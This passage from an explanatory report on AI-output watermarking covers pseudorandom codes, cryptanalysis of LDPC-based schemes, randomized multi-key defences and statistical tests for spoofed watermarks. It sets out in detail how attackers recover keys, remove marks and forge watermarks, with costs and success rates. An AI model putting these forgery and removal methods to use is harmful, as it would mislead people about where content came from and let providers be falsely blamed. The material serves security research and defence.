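The planted XOR assumption has already needed one correction. An early version of Christ and Gunn's paper assumed that planted XOR was hard for matrices whose number of columns is proportional to n. An anonymous CRYPTO 2024 reviewer pointed out that an existing theorem showed this to be false. Christ and Gunn had chosen that size only for convenience, and they repaired the proof by using fewer columns. Their other proof, which assumes subexponential LPN, was unaffected.

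Even when the assumptions hold, an attacker can search for the hidden checks in quasipolynomial time by trying every set of log n positions. This takes about n^(log n) steps, which grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential, so designers need very large n to make the attack infeasible.

### Why standard cryptography is not enough

Providers would rather rely on well-studied tools such as encryption. Cloudflare explains why the two obvious combinations of encryption and error correction fail:

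- Encrypting a message and then applying an error-correcting code leaves the code's structure visible, even though the encrypted message looks random.
- Encoding first and then encrypting hides the structure. But if the encryption rejects altered messages, one flipped bit ruins detection, and if it accepts them, an attacker can forge codewords by making targeted changes to a known one.

One-way functions suffice if errors are rare. In 2024, Surendra Ghentiyala and Venkatesan Guruswami described a construction whose codeword consists of many blocks. Each block holds a random string of ℓ bits followed by ℓ bits that a keyed pseudorandom function computes from it, and the detector accepts if any block matches. To keep the random strings from repeating, ℓ has to grow faster than log n, where n is the codeword length, but then a constant error rate is likely to corrupt every block. With 10% errors,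 a 128-bit block survives about once in 700,000 times.

*Black-Box Crypto is Useless for Pseudorandom Codes* (Garg, Gunn and Wang, 2025) proves that a cleverer design cannot avoid this conflict. The proof gives the encoder and decoder a shared secret table of random bits, which is at least as useful as any pseudorandom function. The table helps only if both look up the same entry, but the encoder chooses its entries before the errors occur and the decoder chooses after seeing the damaged string.

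The proof divides the table's entries into those the decoder reads often and those it rarely reads. Only a few entries can be common, so the provider can copy them into the key. For the rare ones, a constant rate of random errors scatters the decoder's choices so widely that the encoder cannot predict them, and the decoder does just as well with made-up answers. The table is therefore unnecessary, and removing it leaves a code that looks random without any hardness assumption. Such a code cannot exist, because an attacker with unlimited time could always break it.

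Garg and colleagues use a technique by Lin, Mook and Wichs to extend the result to public-key encryption and even to idealised forms of program obfuscation. The theorem covers only "black-box" constructions, which use a tool without depending on how it works inside. It doesn't apply to codes based on LPN because they exploit the structure of the LPN problem, in which the hard-to-recognise string is already a noisy codeword.

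According to Cloudflare, Ghentiyala and Guruswami also showed that Christ and Gunn's codes are pseudorandom under slightly weaker assumptions. In 2024, Noah Golowich and Ankur Moitra instead built a code from a pseudorandom function on short inputs and a secret reordering of the bits. By the theorem above, an arbitrary pseudorandom function can't be enough to build a code that tolerates a constant error rate, so the function needs some special structure.

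Christ and Gunn suggested taking an ordinary error-correcting code, adding noise and shuffling the positions with a secret permutation, but they did not know whether the result would look random. *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* develops this idea to avoid quasipolynomial attacks. It relies on a new conjecture about shuffled codewords, which researchers have had much less time to test than LPN. In June 2025, Garg and colleagues wrote that every known pseudorandom code either had a quasipolynomial attack or relied on an ad hoc assumption.

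### What the attacks cost at real sizes

*Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* estimates how much computation it would take to break the parity-check code at the sizes that text and image watermarks would use. (LDPC stands for low-density parity-check, meaning that the checks are sparse.) It describes three attacks, all of which assume that the attacker has the matrix G, as when anyone can embed the mark.

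To recover the key, the attacker looks for t rows of G that add up to zero. They split the matrix into upper and lower halves, list sums of about t/2 rows from each, and look for a sum that appears in both lists. This takes roughly the square root of the work of a full search. The attacker needs only a few checks to detect the watermark, because they can test each one on many outputs. In the image tests, inversion and added noise left 7.4% of the signs wrong, so a three-position check came out even about 81% of the time, compared with 50% for unmarked images.

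The weak-key attack exploits a shortcut in key generation that builds almost all rows of G by adding t − 1 rows from a small starting set. With n = 131,072 and t = 3, there are about 857,000 possible sums for nearly 130,000 rows, so many rows are bound to be identical. Identical rows produce bits that agree in every codeword except where noise changes them. An attacker only has to look for duplicate rows.

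In the noise-overlay attack, the attacker removes the watermark by solving the LPN problem for one output, which reveals where its errors are, and then adding new errors only in other positions. Randomly placed errors would sometimes cancel existing ones. For example, if 20% of the bits are already wrong, flipping a random 20% leaves 32% wrong, while flipping the same number of correct bits leaves 40% wrong.

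The table lists the estimated number of operations for each attack as a power of two, next to the security level the parameters were meant to provide. Cryptographers usually aim for 128 bits.

| Watermark | Positions per check | Intended level | Key recovery | Weak keys | Noise overlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image, n = 16,384 | 3 | 39 | 22 | 23 | 57 |
| Image, n = 16,384 | 5 | 63 | 34 | 40 | 51 |
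| Image, n = 16,384 | 7 | 86 | 45 | 56 | 49 |
| Text, n = 131,072 | 3 | 48 | 21 | 23 | 72 |
| Text, n = 131,072 | 8 | 121 | 59 | 51 | 74 |
| Text, n = 131,072 | 14 | 202 | 100 | 94 | 73 |

Gunn, Zhao and Song mostly used three positions per check for images, which lets an attacker recover the key in 2²² (about four million) operations. They recommended seven for cryptographic undetectability, which raises this to 2⁴⁵, still within reach of a well-equipped attacker. The weak-key figures need more caution, because they include the work of examining many providers' keys to find a weak one. Practically every image key is weak with three positions per check, but fewer than one in a billion is weak with seven, so a particular provider using seven has little to fear from this attack.

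The cryptanalysts tested the two detection attacks on Stable Diffusion 2.1 with 128 keys and 16 images per key. With three positions per check, key recovery detected 93% of watermarked cases and the weak-key attack detected 96%, both without false alarms. The attacks also worked when the attacker inverted the images with a different model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, though detection by key recovery fell to 61%. Gunn, Zhao and Song had earlier trained a neural network to recognise their watermark, but the network did not learn to do so. This was weak evidence of undetectability, because the signal lies in combinations of positions that such a network is unlikely to find.

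The text watermark had a more basic problem. The cryptanalysts implemented it on a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, with 1,024 tokens per response, and varied the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. At temperatures of 1.0 and 1.2, the provider's own detector could not find the watermark. At 1.4 it found the watermark in 60% of responses, but the text often switched between languages, and at higher temperatures it was nearly unreadable. This supports the earlier estimate that ordinary text has too little entropy for the simplest version of the scheme. The cryptanalysts tested only that version, on this model and one smaller one.

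### Keeping the matrix secret

If the provider keeps G secret, as it must to prevent false attribution, the three attacks no longer work as described. An attacker can still search for checks on three positions by testing every set of three. A few hundred inverted images are enough to identify the true checks, which have even parity 81% of the time. This search is infeasible for checks on seven positions.

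A successful search would allow forgery as well as detection. The attacker could use the recovered checks to construct new codewords and put them into any image, without copying a genuine latent. They would not need every check. Under Christ and Gunn's rule, a detector with 16,000 checks flags a string when about 59% of them come out even. An attacker who knows 18% of the checks can reach that level, because about half of the rest will come out even by chance. If inversion gets 7.4% of the signs wrong, the attacker needs to know about 29%.

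The forger gains little from this work, however, because copying the latent of one genuine image is much easier. Breaking the signatures used by Lin and colleagues would matter far more, because their scheme's unforgeability depends on the signature and the hash. A forger could then sign any text and backdate it to before the break.

### Proposed repairs

*Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* proposes a key generation method that makes duplicate rows extremely unlikely. The provider chooses the secret checks at random, then calculates G from them. Generating a key this way takes about n³ operations instead of n², but the provider only does it once. The method is close to the procedure in Christ and Gunn's formal definition. They had introduced the faster shortcut in an overview, to make one proof easier to follow, and the implementations adopted it or a variant.

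Longer codes would counter the other two attacks, but no current output is long enough. For noise overlay to require 2¹²⁸ operations, n must exceed 2²⁴, about 17 million bits. The largest initial latent considered in the cryptanalysis has 2¹⁶ numbers, so it is 256 times too small. A text would need at least half a million tokens. More positions per check would also make key recovery harder, but the detector would tolerate fewer errors.

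The image watermark is also weaker because it carries a message as well as a yes-or-no mark. Decoding the message reliably requires checks on very few positions, which makes an exhaustive search easy. The watermark also adds noise to only 1.8% of the bits in its usual setting, and LPN gets easier as noise decreases. The cryptanalysts recommend more noise and a different way of carrying messages. They also suggest that image watermarks might give up undetectability and concentrate on robustness. Doing so would sacrifice the proof that outsiders cannot recognise the mark and remove one obstacle to forgery by learning.

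Neither of Christ and Gunn's security theorems covers the settings that implementers chose. The theorem based on subexponential LPN assumes that each check covers about 4 log₂ n positions. For the image watermark that would be 56, but its checks cover between three and seven. The theorem based on planted XOR assumes far fewer checks than the implementation has. A break at these settings therefore does not refute LPN or planted XOR.

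### Where the proofs stop

The proofs assume that keys stay secret, but every server that generates watermarked output needs an embedding key. An attacker who steals the key of a pseudorandom code can mark any content. Theft of the secret checks is just as dangerous, because anyone who knows them can calculate strings that satisfy them. In the design by Lin and colleagues, theft of the signing key removes all protection. The provider can then replace the key, but must either stop recognising older outputs or keep accepting forgeries made with the old key.

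In their original proof, Christ and Gunn overlooked that an editor's changes to one codeword in a long response could depend on the codewords before it. They fixed this by masking each codeword with random bits. The cryptanalysts also found an error in their formula for the largest usable t, the number of positions per check. With 130,000 checks and an error rate of 20%, the original formula allows six positions per check and the corrected one only four. A detector set up using the original formula would often miss genuine output.

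A watermark can fail without any mistake or broken assumption. No hardness assumption can protect a detector from the crop-and-resize edit that Francati and colleagues tested, or from a forger who copies a genuine latent into another picture.

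## Randomized keys added to an existing watermark

A provider can defend a watermark it already has by changing how it uses its keys. Aremu and colleagues propose that the provider hold r secret keys instead of one and draw a key at random for every query. The watermark itself stays as it is, so the same procedure works for green-list text and for Tree-Ring images:

1. For each query, the provider picks one of the r keys, each with equal probability, and generates the output with that key in the usual way.
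2. To check a text or image, the provider runs the detector once with each key.
3. If no key detects a watermark, the provider treats the content as someone else's. If exactly one does, the provider accepts the content as genuine. If two or more do, the provider rejects it as a forgery.

A genuine output carries the signal of one key, so it should set off one detector. An attacker who studies thousands of outputs learns a mixture of all the keys' signals, so a forgery tends to set off several detectors. Gu and colleagues had seen this effect in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023), when they trained a model on texts watermarked with two keys, half with each. The model learned each watermark less well than when all the texts shared a key, but its outputs contained both. They suggested that using several keys might defend against spoofing.

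### What a mixture of keys looks like

A calculation with the settings that Aremu and colleagues used, a green list of a quarter of the vocabulary and a bonus of δ = 4, shows why the mixture makes forgeries detectable. Suppose many tokens are about equally likely in some context. With one key, the bonus makes each green token about 3.8 times as frequent as in ordinary text and cuts each red token to 7% of its usual frequency, so an attacker who compares frequencies can easily tell green tokens from red ones.

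With four keys, the attacker sees the average over four different green lists:

| Keys under which a token is green | Share of the vocabulary | Frequency compared with ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 0.07 |
| One | 42% | 1.0 |
| Two | 21% | 1.9 |
| Three | 5% | 2.9 |
| Four | 0.4% | 3.8 |

A token that is green under only one key is very common in a quarter of the outputs and rare in the rest. These effects cancel out, so the token looks ordinary overall. The tokens that stand out are green under two or more keys, with an average of 2.2 keys.

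Suppose that half the tokens in a 200-token forgery come from this conspicuous group and the other half are green only by chance. About 80 tokens are then green under each of the four keys, compared with the 50 expected by chance. The z-score is about 4.9 for every key, so the provider rejects the text.

### Correcting the threshold for several keys

Every additional key gives unmarked content another chance to set off a detector. Four detectors that each flag 1% of human-written texts would together flag about 3.9%. Aremu and colleagues keep the overall rate at 1% by making each detector stricter. If each key has a false-positive rate α and the keys' scores on unmarked text are independent, at least one key responds with probability 1 − (1 − α)^r. Setting this to 0.01 gives

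α = 1 − 0.99^(1/r),

which is known as the Šidák correction. With four keys, α is about 0.25%. If the scores follow a bell curve, the z threshold rises from 2.33 to 2.81. For the 200-token text with a quarter of the vocabulary on the green list, the detector then needs 68 green tokens instead of 65.

The correction assumes that the keys' scores are independent, but the provider can avoid this assumption. Aremu, Poppi and Lukas (2026), in *Constitution-Guided Watermarking*, point out that giving each of r keys a false-positive rate of 0.01/r keeps the total at most 1% even if the scores are related. With four keys, the rate per key is 0.25% instead of 0.251%, so dropping the assumption makes the test only slightly stricter.

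An overall false-positive rate of 1% is lenient compared with the threshold of z > 4 that Kirchenbauer and colleagues use, at which about one human text in 30,000 sets off the detector. A provider might prefer the stricter threshold, but it would weaken the exactly-one rule, because a forgery that passes the threshold under one key can then fall below it under the other. Aremu and colleagues give an example of a text that scored 4.93 under one key and 3.59 under the other. With two keys, the threshold at the 1% rate is 2.57, so both detectors responded and the rule rejected the text. With a threshold of 4, only the first would have responded and the rule would have accepted the text.

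### The bound for a blind attacker

Aremu and colleagues call an attacker blind if they cannot reliably sort the provider's outputs by key. An informed attacker receives samples labelled with the key that produced them. The theoretical guarantee covers only blind attackers.

Suppose that a forgery sets off each of the r detectors with the same probability p, and that the detectors respond independently. There are r choices for the one detector that responds, and the other r − 1 must stay silent, so the rule accepts the forgery with probability

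r · p · (1 − p)^(r−1).

With four keys, a weak forgery with p = 5% passes 17% of the time, because usually no detector responds. A strong one with p = 75% passes 5% of the time, because usually several do. The forger does best in between. The derivative of the formula with respect to p is r(1 − p)^(r−2)(1 − rp), which is zero at p = 1/r. Putting that value into the formula gives the bound:

Pr[exactly one key responds] ≤ (1 − 1/r)^(r−1).

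| Keys (r) | False-positive rate per key | z threshold | Bound on forgery success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2.33 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50% | 2.57 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.33% | 2.71 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.25% | 2.81 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 0.13% | 3.02 | 0.39 |

The formula does not include the number of outputs the attacker has collected, so the bound applies to any number as long as its assumptions hold.

However, the bound never approaches zero. As r grows, (1 − 1/r)^(r−1) tends to 1/e, or about 0.37, so going from four keys to a thousand lowers the bound by only about five percentage points. Aremu and colleagues define a watermark as forgery-resistant if every efficient attacker's chance of success is negligible, and 37% is far from negligible. The bound is also uninformative about weak attacks. If a forger succeeds 30% of the time against a single key, the bound does not show that using four keys would reduce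 that rate.

The limit applies to a single attempt. If five forgeries each independently have a 42% chance of passing, at least one passes 93% of the time. An attacker who wants to embarrass a provider can publish all five without having access to the detector or knowing which will pass.

### Why missing labels do not make the outcomes independent

Aremu and colleagues originally argued that an attacker without key labels has no reason to favour one key over another, so the forgery should be equally likely to trigger any of the detectors, however much unlabelled data the attacker has. This symmetry gives equal probabilities at best, but the bound also requires independence.

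For example, an attacker may copy the initial latent of one genuine image without knowing which of the four keys produced it. Each key is equally likely, so p is 25% for every detector. But the copied latent contains one key's signal, so one detector responds and the other three almost never do. The forgery therefore passes nearly every time, whereas the formula for independent detectors gives 42%.

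Even the equal probabilities hold only on average over all the keys a provider might have drawn. A real provider keeps the same few keys, and one green list may be easier to imitate than the others. Suppose an attacker's forgeries set off one detector 90% of the time and each of the other three 5% of the time. Exactly one detector then goes off about 79% of the time, even though the attacker has no labels and doesn't know which key they are imitating.

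Aremu and colleagues found that keys give scores centred near zero to unwatermarked text and to genuine outputs made with a different key, which supports the threshold correction. This is weak evidence about forgeries, because forgers choose their texts to raise the scores.

Aremu and colleagues have worded their claim more carefully over time. In their abstract for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, they call the defence "provably forgery-resistant" however many outputs the attacker collects, provided the attacker cannot easily tell the keys' watermarks apart. The attacker who copies a latent meets that condition and still succeeds. In the latest version of the paper, they describe a conditional bound and write that their clustering experiments "do not prove that detector outcomes are independent".

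In October 2026, Aremu, Poppi and Lukas also listed equal probabilities and independence as assumptions separate from the attacker's blindness. They clarified that p describes the attacker's forgeries, not the detector's false-positive rate. An earlier statement of the theorem had used α for both. If forgeries behaved like unmarked text, only about 1% would pass and nobody would need a defence.

### Tests on forged text

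Aremu and colleagues tested the defence on four versions of the green list:

- Soft and Hard derive the list from the preceding token. Soft favours green tokens, and Hard forbids red ones.
- SelfHash is the variant with a longer context that Jovanović and colleagues had learned to forge.
- Unigram uses the same green list at every position.

The main attack was the averaging method of Jovanović and colleagues, which estimates the favoured tokens from many responses. The attacker collected 10,000 responses and, in the stronger setting, had Mistral-7B, the same model as the provider. Aremu and colleagues then tested forgeries on 100 prompts from each of two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and RealHarmfulQ, and averaged the results over five random seeds. A forgery succeeded if the provider's rule accepted it and language-model judges rated it harmful.

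With a single key, 64% to 80% of forgeries succeeded, depending on the watermark and the prompt collection, compared with 15% to 26% with four keys. The table gives the results for two of the watermarks. In the "any key" columns, the provider also draws a random key for each output but accepts content if at least one key detects a watermark.

| Watermark and number of keys | AdvBench, any key | AdvBench, exactly one | RealHarmfulQ, any key | RealHarmfulQ, exactly one |
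|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfHash, 1 | 75% | 75% | 67% | 67% |
| SelfHash, 2 | 68% | 53% | 64% | 49% |
| SelfHash, 3 | 56% | 33% | 56% | 31% |
| SelfHash, 4 | 50% | 26% | 42% | 23% |
| Unigram, 1 | 77% | 77% | 64% | 64% |
| Unigram, 2 | 73% | 56% | 62% | 49% |
| Unigram, 3 | 70% | 12% | 55% | 14% |
| Unigram, 4 | 68% | 16% | 56% | 16% |

On AdvBench, going from one key to four cut the success rate of forgeries against SelfHash from 75% to 26%. The "any key" columns show that about half of that drop came from forgeries that no longer set off any detector, and the other half from forgeries that set off more than one, which the exactly-one rule rejects. For Unigram, nearly all of the drop came from the exactly-one rule, probably because Unigram's fixed lists are so easy to learn that the attacker picks up several of them.

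The results were similar for five other provider models, with Mistral-7B as the attacker. With four keys, 14% to 22% of SelfHash forgeries and 5% to 13% of Unigram forgeries succeeded on AdvBench. Aremu and colleagues also tested up to eight keys with a 13-billion-parameter provider model. Forgery success on AdvBench fell from 75% to 21% with four keys, and to 12% with eight.

Forgery by distillation succeeded even less often against the defence. Aremu and colleagues generated 10,000 responses per key with Llama-7B and trained Mistral-7B on them. With one key, 82% of forgeries on AdvBench and 74% on RealHarmfulQ succeeded. With four keys, the rates were 6% and 1%. About half of the four-key forgeries would have passed under the any-key rule, so the trained model had learned to produce the watermark but produced several keys' watermarks at once, as in the experiment by Gu and colleagues.

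Aremu and colleagues also tried drawing both the key and the watermarking method at random from the four versions. This lowered the averaging attack's success rate to 9% on AdvBench and 13% on RealHarmfulQ, the lowest rates for that attack with four keys on Mistral-7B. The bound does not carry over to mixed methods without a separate argument because, as Aremu, Poppi and Lukas note, forgeries may be more likely to trigger one method's detector than another's.

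The averaging and distillation attacks predate the exactly-one rule and were designed to produce the strongest possible signal. An attacker who knows the rule has a reason to produce a weaker one. Without access to the provider's detector, they could set up the same watermark on an open model with four keys of their own, forge text from its outputs, and weaken the forged signal until about one detector in four responds. If the detectors responded independently, the success rate could approach 42%, compared with the 15% to 26% measured.

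The team that proposed the defence ran all of these tests. In a later paper, *Constitution-Guided Watermarking*, team members Aremu, Poppi and Lukas offer the defence as an optional addition, but they used a single pair of keys in their experiments and ran no forgery attacks. Jovanović and colleagues forged text against a provider with several keys, but that was before anyone had proposed the exactly-one rule.

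### Two-key results above the bound

With two keys the bound is 50%, but two results in the table exceed it. On AdvBench, 53% of the SelfHash forgeries and 56% of the Unigram forgeries succeeded.

Sampling error could explain this if 50% were the right comparison. Each figure averages 500 runs, five seeds on each of 100 prompts. If the five runs on the same prompt tend to have the same outcome, the test amounts to about 100 independent trials. The standard error is then five percentage points, which puts SelfHash only 0.6 standard errors above the bound and Unigram 1.2. If all 500 runs are independent, the standard error is 2.2 points. Sampling error could still explain the SelfHash result, but the Unigram result is 2.7 standard errors above the bound.

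However, the 50% limit applies to detection alone, and Aremu and colleagues count a forgery as successful only if it is also harmful. With one key and 10,000 training samples, up to 100% of forgeries passed the detector when they ignored harmfulness, but only 75% to 77% counted as successes on AdvBench. This suggests that about a quarter of the forgeries were not harmful enough. If that share was similar with two keys, the success rate would be at most about 38% for independent detectors with equal probabilities.

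Aremu and colleagues report two-key results on AdvBench for six provider models and two watermarks. All twelve are between 40% and 56%, and chance is unlikely to explain why they all exceed 38%. The exact share of harmful forgeries in these runs could change the comparison, but the results suggest that the assumptions behind the bound do not hold for two keys. Either the attacker imitates one key better than the other, or individual forgeries lean towards one key.

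### Tests on Tree-Ring images

For images, Aremu and colleagues used the Tree-Ring watermark and an attack that averages watermarked images to extract their common pattern, then adds that pattern to natural photographs. They tested 100 face photographs from the CelebA collection and repeated the experiment ten times. A forgery succeeded if it passed the detection rule, whether or not the image was harmful. Every forgery passed with one key, and 2% passed with four keys.

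The 2% success rate depends on how many images the attacker averaged. With four keys, 45% of forgeries passed when the attacker averaged only five images, but 2% passed with 200 or more. This is probably because five images cannot be split evenly among four keys, so at least two share a key, and that key's pattern dominates the average. Hundreds of images contain nearly equal shares of all four patterns, so their average sets off several detectors or none.

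An attacker with 5,000 images can choose to average only five of them, so the 45% result is the one that matters for security. It is slightly above the four-key bound of 42%. Aremu and colleagues are right that collecting more images does not help the attacker, but only because an attack with very few images already works about as well as the bound allows.

### Sorting outputs by key

The bound no longer applies if the attacker can work out which outputs share a key. They can then learn from only one group and forge the watermark of that key, which triggers exactly one detector.

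Aremu and colleagues tested SelfHash with four keys against an informed attacker, who had texts labelled by key. The attacker trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to predict the key of new texts. With 100 labelled texts per key, this classifier was right 38% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and with 5,000 it was right 92% of the time. The attacker used it to sort 10,000 unlabelled responses by predicted key, then trained the forgery model on the largest group. Up to 65% of the forgeries succeeded, compared with 75% when the provider used a single key.

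Aremu and colleagues suggest that success levelled off at 65% because the largest group still contained wrongly sorted texts. Four keys share the responses about equally, so the group was also much smaller than the 10,000 responses used against a single key, which might explain part of the gap.

They consider labels unrealistic, since an attacker would need to breach the provider's systems to get them. But an attacker may be able to sort outputs without labels. In the latest version of their paper, they tested this with clustering, which groups similar texts. Texts made with the same key overuse the same words, so those words can reveal which texts belong together.

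The attacker counts how often each word (for Unigram) or pair of neighbouring words (for SelfHash) appears in each text, and adjusts the counts for how common the word or pair is in ordinary text. The attacker then uses k-means clustering to sort the texts into four groups and trains the forgery model on the largest. The table compares this attacker with the informed attacker.

| Texts per key | SelfHash, labelled | SelfHash, unlabelled | Unigram, unlabelled |
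|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6% | 2% | 18% |
| 200 | not reported | 3% | 33% |
| 500 | 59% | 5% | 45% |
| 1,000 | not reported | 35% | 57% |
| 5,000 | 65% | 38% | 62% |

The attacker in the unlabelled columns knows the watermarking scheme and the number of keys. Aremu and colleagues also tested attackers who don't know one or both of these. An attacker who doesn't know the number of keys tries splitting the texts into two to seven groups and keeps the grouping that separates them best. Across all settings, the highest success rate was 62% for Unigram and 45% for SelfHash, both above the bound of 42%.

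An attacker who did not know the scheme had almost no success against SelfHash, even with 5,000 texts per key. A provider should not rely on this, because security researchers assume that attackers know everything but the keys. The texts are also cheap to collect, since 5,000 for each of four keys takes 20,000 queries, or about $28 at the price Jovanović and colleagues paid. Success was still rising slowly at the largest sample tested, and Aremu and colleagues warn against treating any of the measured success rates as an upper limit.

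These attacks show that an attacker stays blind only if the watermark's outputs contain too little information to sort them by key. Unigram leaves the same bias in every sentence, so it is easy to forge and its outputs are easy to sort. With SelfHash, an attacker needs far more text to sort the outputs, so the defence helps more than it does with Unigram. If a watermark left no measurable bias, nobody could sort its outputs, but it would already resist forgery by learning with a single key.

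How the provider assigns keys can also reveal them. *Constitution-Guided Watermarking* describes a system in which the provider writes rules that assign different watermark settings to different types of request, such as medical advice or editing. Aremu, Poppi and Lukas warn that users choose their own prompts, so an attacker can collect outputs for one type of request. If the provider also tied each key to a type of request, the attacker would know which outputs shared a key. The provider therefore has to draw the key at random within each type.

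### Forging from a single output

Forgery by reuse succeeds against this defence however well the provider hides its key assignments. A genuine output contains one key's signal, so copying that signal to other content triggers exactly one detector, which is the pattern the rule was designed to accept.

Aremu and colleagues test Tree-Ring with four keys against the attack that imprints the latent of one watermarked image on another picture. In their example, the four detectors returned p-values of 0.001, 0.173, 0.229 and 0.505. At a false-positive rate of 0.25% per key, only the first counts as a detection, so the provider accepts the forgery as its own.

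They attribute this to Tree-Ring not randomising its watermark enough, and call image watermarks that withstand such attacks an open problem. More randomness alone would not solve it, because the attacker copies whatever varies from one image to the next along with the rest of the watermark. The PRC watermark uses a fresh pseudorandom codeword for every image, and Wang and colleagues still forged it from a single image in 69% to 100% of cases.

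Small edits to a genuine text have the same effect. In the earlier example, inserting "not" into a 200-token text about vaccine safety lowered its z-score from 4.9 to 4.7, which is still above the four-key threshold of 2.81, so the right key still detects the watermark. Each of the other three keys detects a watermark by chance about 0.25% of the time, so the exactly-one rule accepts the altered text in more than 99% of cases. Aremu and colleagues exclude such attacks from their threat model.

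### Several keys in the same output

Pang and colleagues (2024) studied a different use of several keys, in which the provider embeds all of their watermarks in every output. Aremu and colleagues object that this can lower output quality and stops protecting the provider once an attacker has collected enough samples. Because every output contains the same combination of signals, an attacker can learn it as if it were a single watermark. When each output has its own key, an attacker who learns from many outputs produces a mixture of signals that differs from every genuine output, and the provider can use that difference to reject the forgery.

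The experiments do not show which approach resists forgery better. An early version of the paper labelled the any-key results "Kirchenbauer" and presented them as an earlier multi-key defence. In the latest version, Aremu and colleagues rename them "any-key" and explain that this comparison also uses one key per output, so it does not test embedding every key at once.

*Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026) proposes embedding two keys in each text, one that the provider publishes so that anyone can check for the watermark and one that it keeps private. In a genuine text, both keys influence the choice of tokens equally, so the differences between their scores are symmetric around zero. A forger who uses the published key can raise that key's score but not the private key's, and the imbalance reveals the forgery. The provider tests for this imbalance in any text where it detects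 the watermark, with a false-positive rate of one in 1,000.

With randomized keys, detecting a second key is evidence of forgery, whereas with a public and a private key, the evidence is the lack of a matching second signal. Using a public and a private key protects against someone who has the public key, but it might not stop an attacker who learns the watermark from the provider's outputs. Every output contains both signals, so the attacker would learn them together, and the scores might then balance as they do in genuine text.

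## Statistical tests that look for signs of forgery

A provider can also leave the watermark and its keys unchanged and examine suspicious content after the detector has flagged it. The tests in this section assume that a forger copies a watermark imperfectly and that the errors follow a recognisable pattern. The exactly-one rule also exploits such a pattern, but the provider must first generate its outputs with several keys. The text test below needs no such preparation, so a provider could apply it to text it watermarked years ago.

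### Green tokens in common phrases

A forger who learns a green list from the provider's outputs sees common phrases thousands of times and most other phrases never. The forger can therefore choose a green token after a familiar phrase but has to guess after an unfamiliar one. The provider's generator has the key, so it favours green tokens equally after common and rare phrases. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2024) based a test on this difference in *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks*.

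The test measures whether green tokens cluster in common phrases. For each position t in the text, let xₜ be 1 if the token is green and 0 if it is red, and let yₜ score how common the phrase ending there is. The statistic is the correlation between the two, where x̄ and ȳ are the averages over the text:

S = Σ (xₜ − x̄)(yₜ − ȳ) / √( Σ (xₜ − x̄)² · Σ (yₜ − ȳ)² ).

If colour and commonness are independent, then √T · S follows a standard normal distribution in a long text of T tokens, so the provider can convert it into a p-value. In practice, Gloaguen and colleagues correlate ranks instead of raw values to limit the effect of outliers, and they skip repeated phrases.

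Suppose half the tokens in a forged text are in common phrases, and 55% of those are green, compared with 45% of the rest. A genuine text might have 50% green tokens in both groups. The watermark detector gives both texts the same score because it only counts green tokens. In the forged text, the correlation S between being green and being in a common phrase is 0.1, so √T · S is 1.4 for 200 tokens and 3.2 for 1,000. The threshold for a test with a 1% false-alarm rate is about 2.6, so the test would usually miss the short forgery and catch the long one.

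### Two versions of the test

The green-token bonus hardly affects predictable choices, such as "Obama" after "Barack", and predictable phrases tend to be common. Genuine text is therefore slightly less green in common phrases, so the average correlation between greenness and commonness is below zero, by an amount that depends on the text. Gloaguen and colleagues tried using a single estimate of this average, from 512,000 tokens of watermarked text, but the test then raised more false alarms than it should have.

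Their main version estimates the average separately for each text. The provider gives its model the first 25 tokens of the suspicious text, lets it write a watermarked continuation of the same length, and compares the two correlations:

Z = (S_suspicious − S_new) / √(1/T + 1/T′),

where T and T′ are the lengths of the two texts without the opening. To score how common a phrase is, the provider counts its tokens' joint appearances in a public collection of web text, which stands in for the forger's unknown training data. The choice of collection mattered little, and even a collection of mathematical texts worked reasonably well. Gloaguen and colleagues call this version Reprompting, but it has nothing to do with the image attack of that name.

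A version called Standard needs no model and takes less computation. It scores only how common the earliest token in the context is, which has little to do with how predictable the current token is. Colour was close enough to independent of this score when the green list depended on three preceding tokens, but not when it depended on one or two. The score also reflects less of what the forger knows, so this version detects fewer forgeries.

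### How much text the test needs

Gloaguen and colleagues watermarked a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and forged its watermark with the averaging attack of Jovanović and colleagues, trained on 30,000 responses, and with distillation, trained on 640,000. They joined several forged texts to reach each length and kept only those that the watermark detector accepted. The table gives the share of forgeries that the test caught at a 1% false-alarm rate, using the version of the test with a comparison text unless stated otherwise.

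| Attack | Preceding tokens that set the green list | 500 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 1 | 62% | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Averaging | 2 | 16% | 37% | 73% | 91% |
| Averaging | 3 | 47% | 85% | 99% | 100% |
| Averaging, no comparison text | 3 | 27% | 55% | 88% | 97% |
| Distillation | 1 | 48% | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| Distillation | 2 | 57% | 91% | 100% | 100% |

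The three-token rows are not directly comparable with the others because Gloaguen and colleagues used a stronger watermark there to make forgery reliable. Distillation could not reliably forge the watermark in that setting. The test raised false alarms on 0% to 1% of genuine watermarked texts, as intended.

These text lengths are a serious limitation, since 3,000 tokens is more than 2,000 words. The test caught only 10% to 14% of 200-token forgeries of SelfHash, the variant with a longer context. A forged social media post or short product review would usually go undetected.

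A provider can join several texts from the same source and test them together. Ten forged 300-token posts from one account give about as much evidence as one 3,000-token forgery. But the provider has to know that the posts share a source, and a forger can spread them over several accounts.

Collecting more training text makes forgeries harder to detect, but only slowly. When Gloaguen and colleagues gave the distillation attack nine times as much training text, the share of 1,000-token forgeries detected at a 0.1% false-alarm rate fell from 94% to 87%.

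The test also works on some watermarks without green lists, with mixed results. Against a scheme by Scott Aaronson that uses the key to steer the random choice of each token, it caught about 90% of 500-token forgeries, but the false-alarm rate was about 2% instead of 1%. A scheme by Kuditipudi and colleagues reads its random numbers from a stored sequence, starting at one of several points. The test caught 65% of forgeries with four possible starting points and 30% with 256.

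### Forged texts that the test misses

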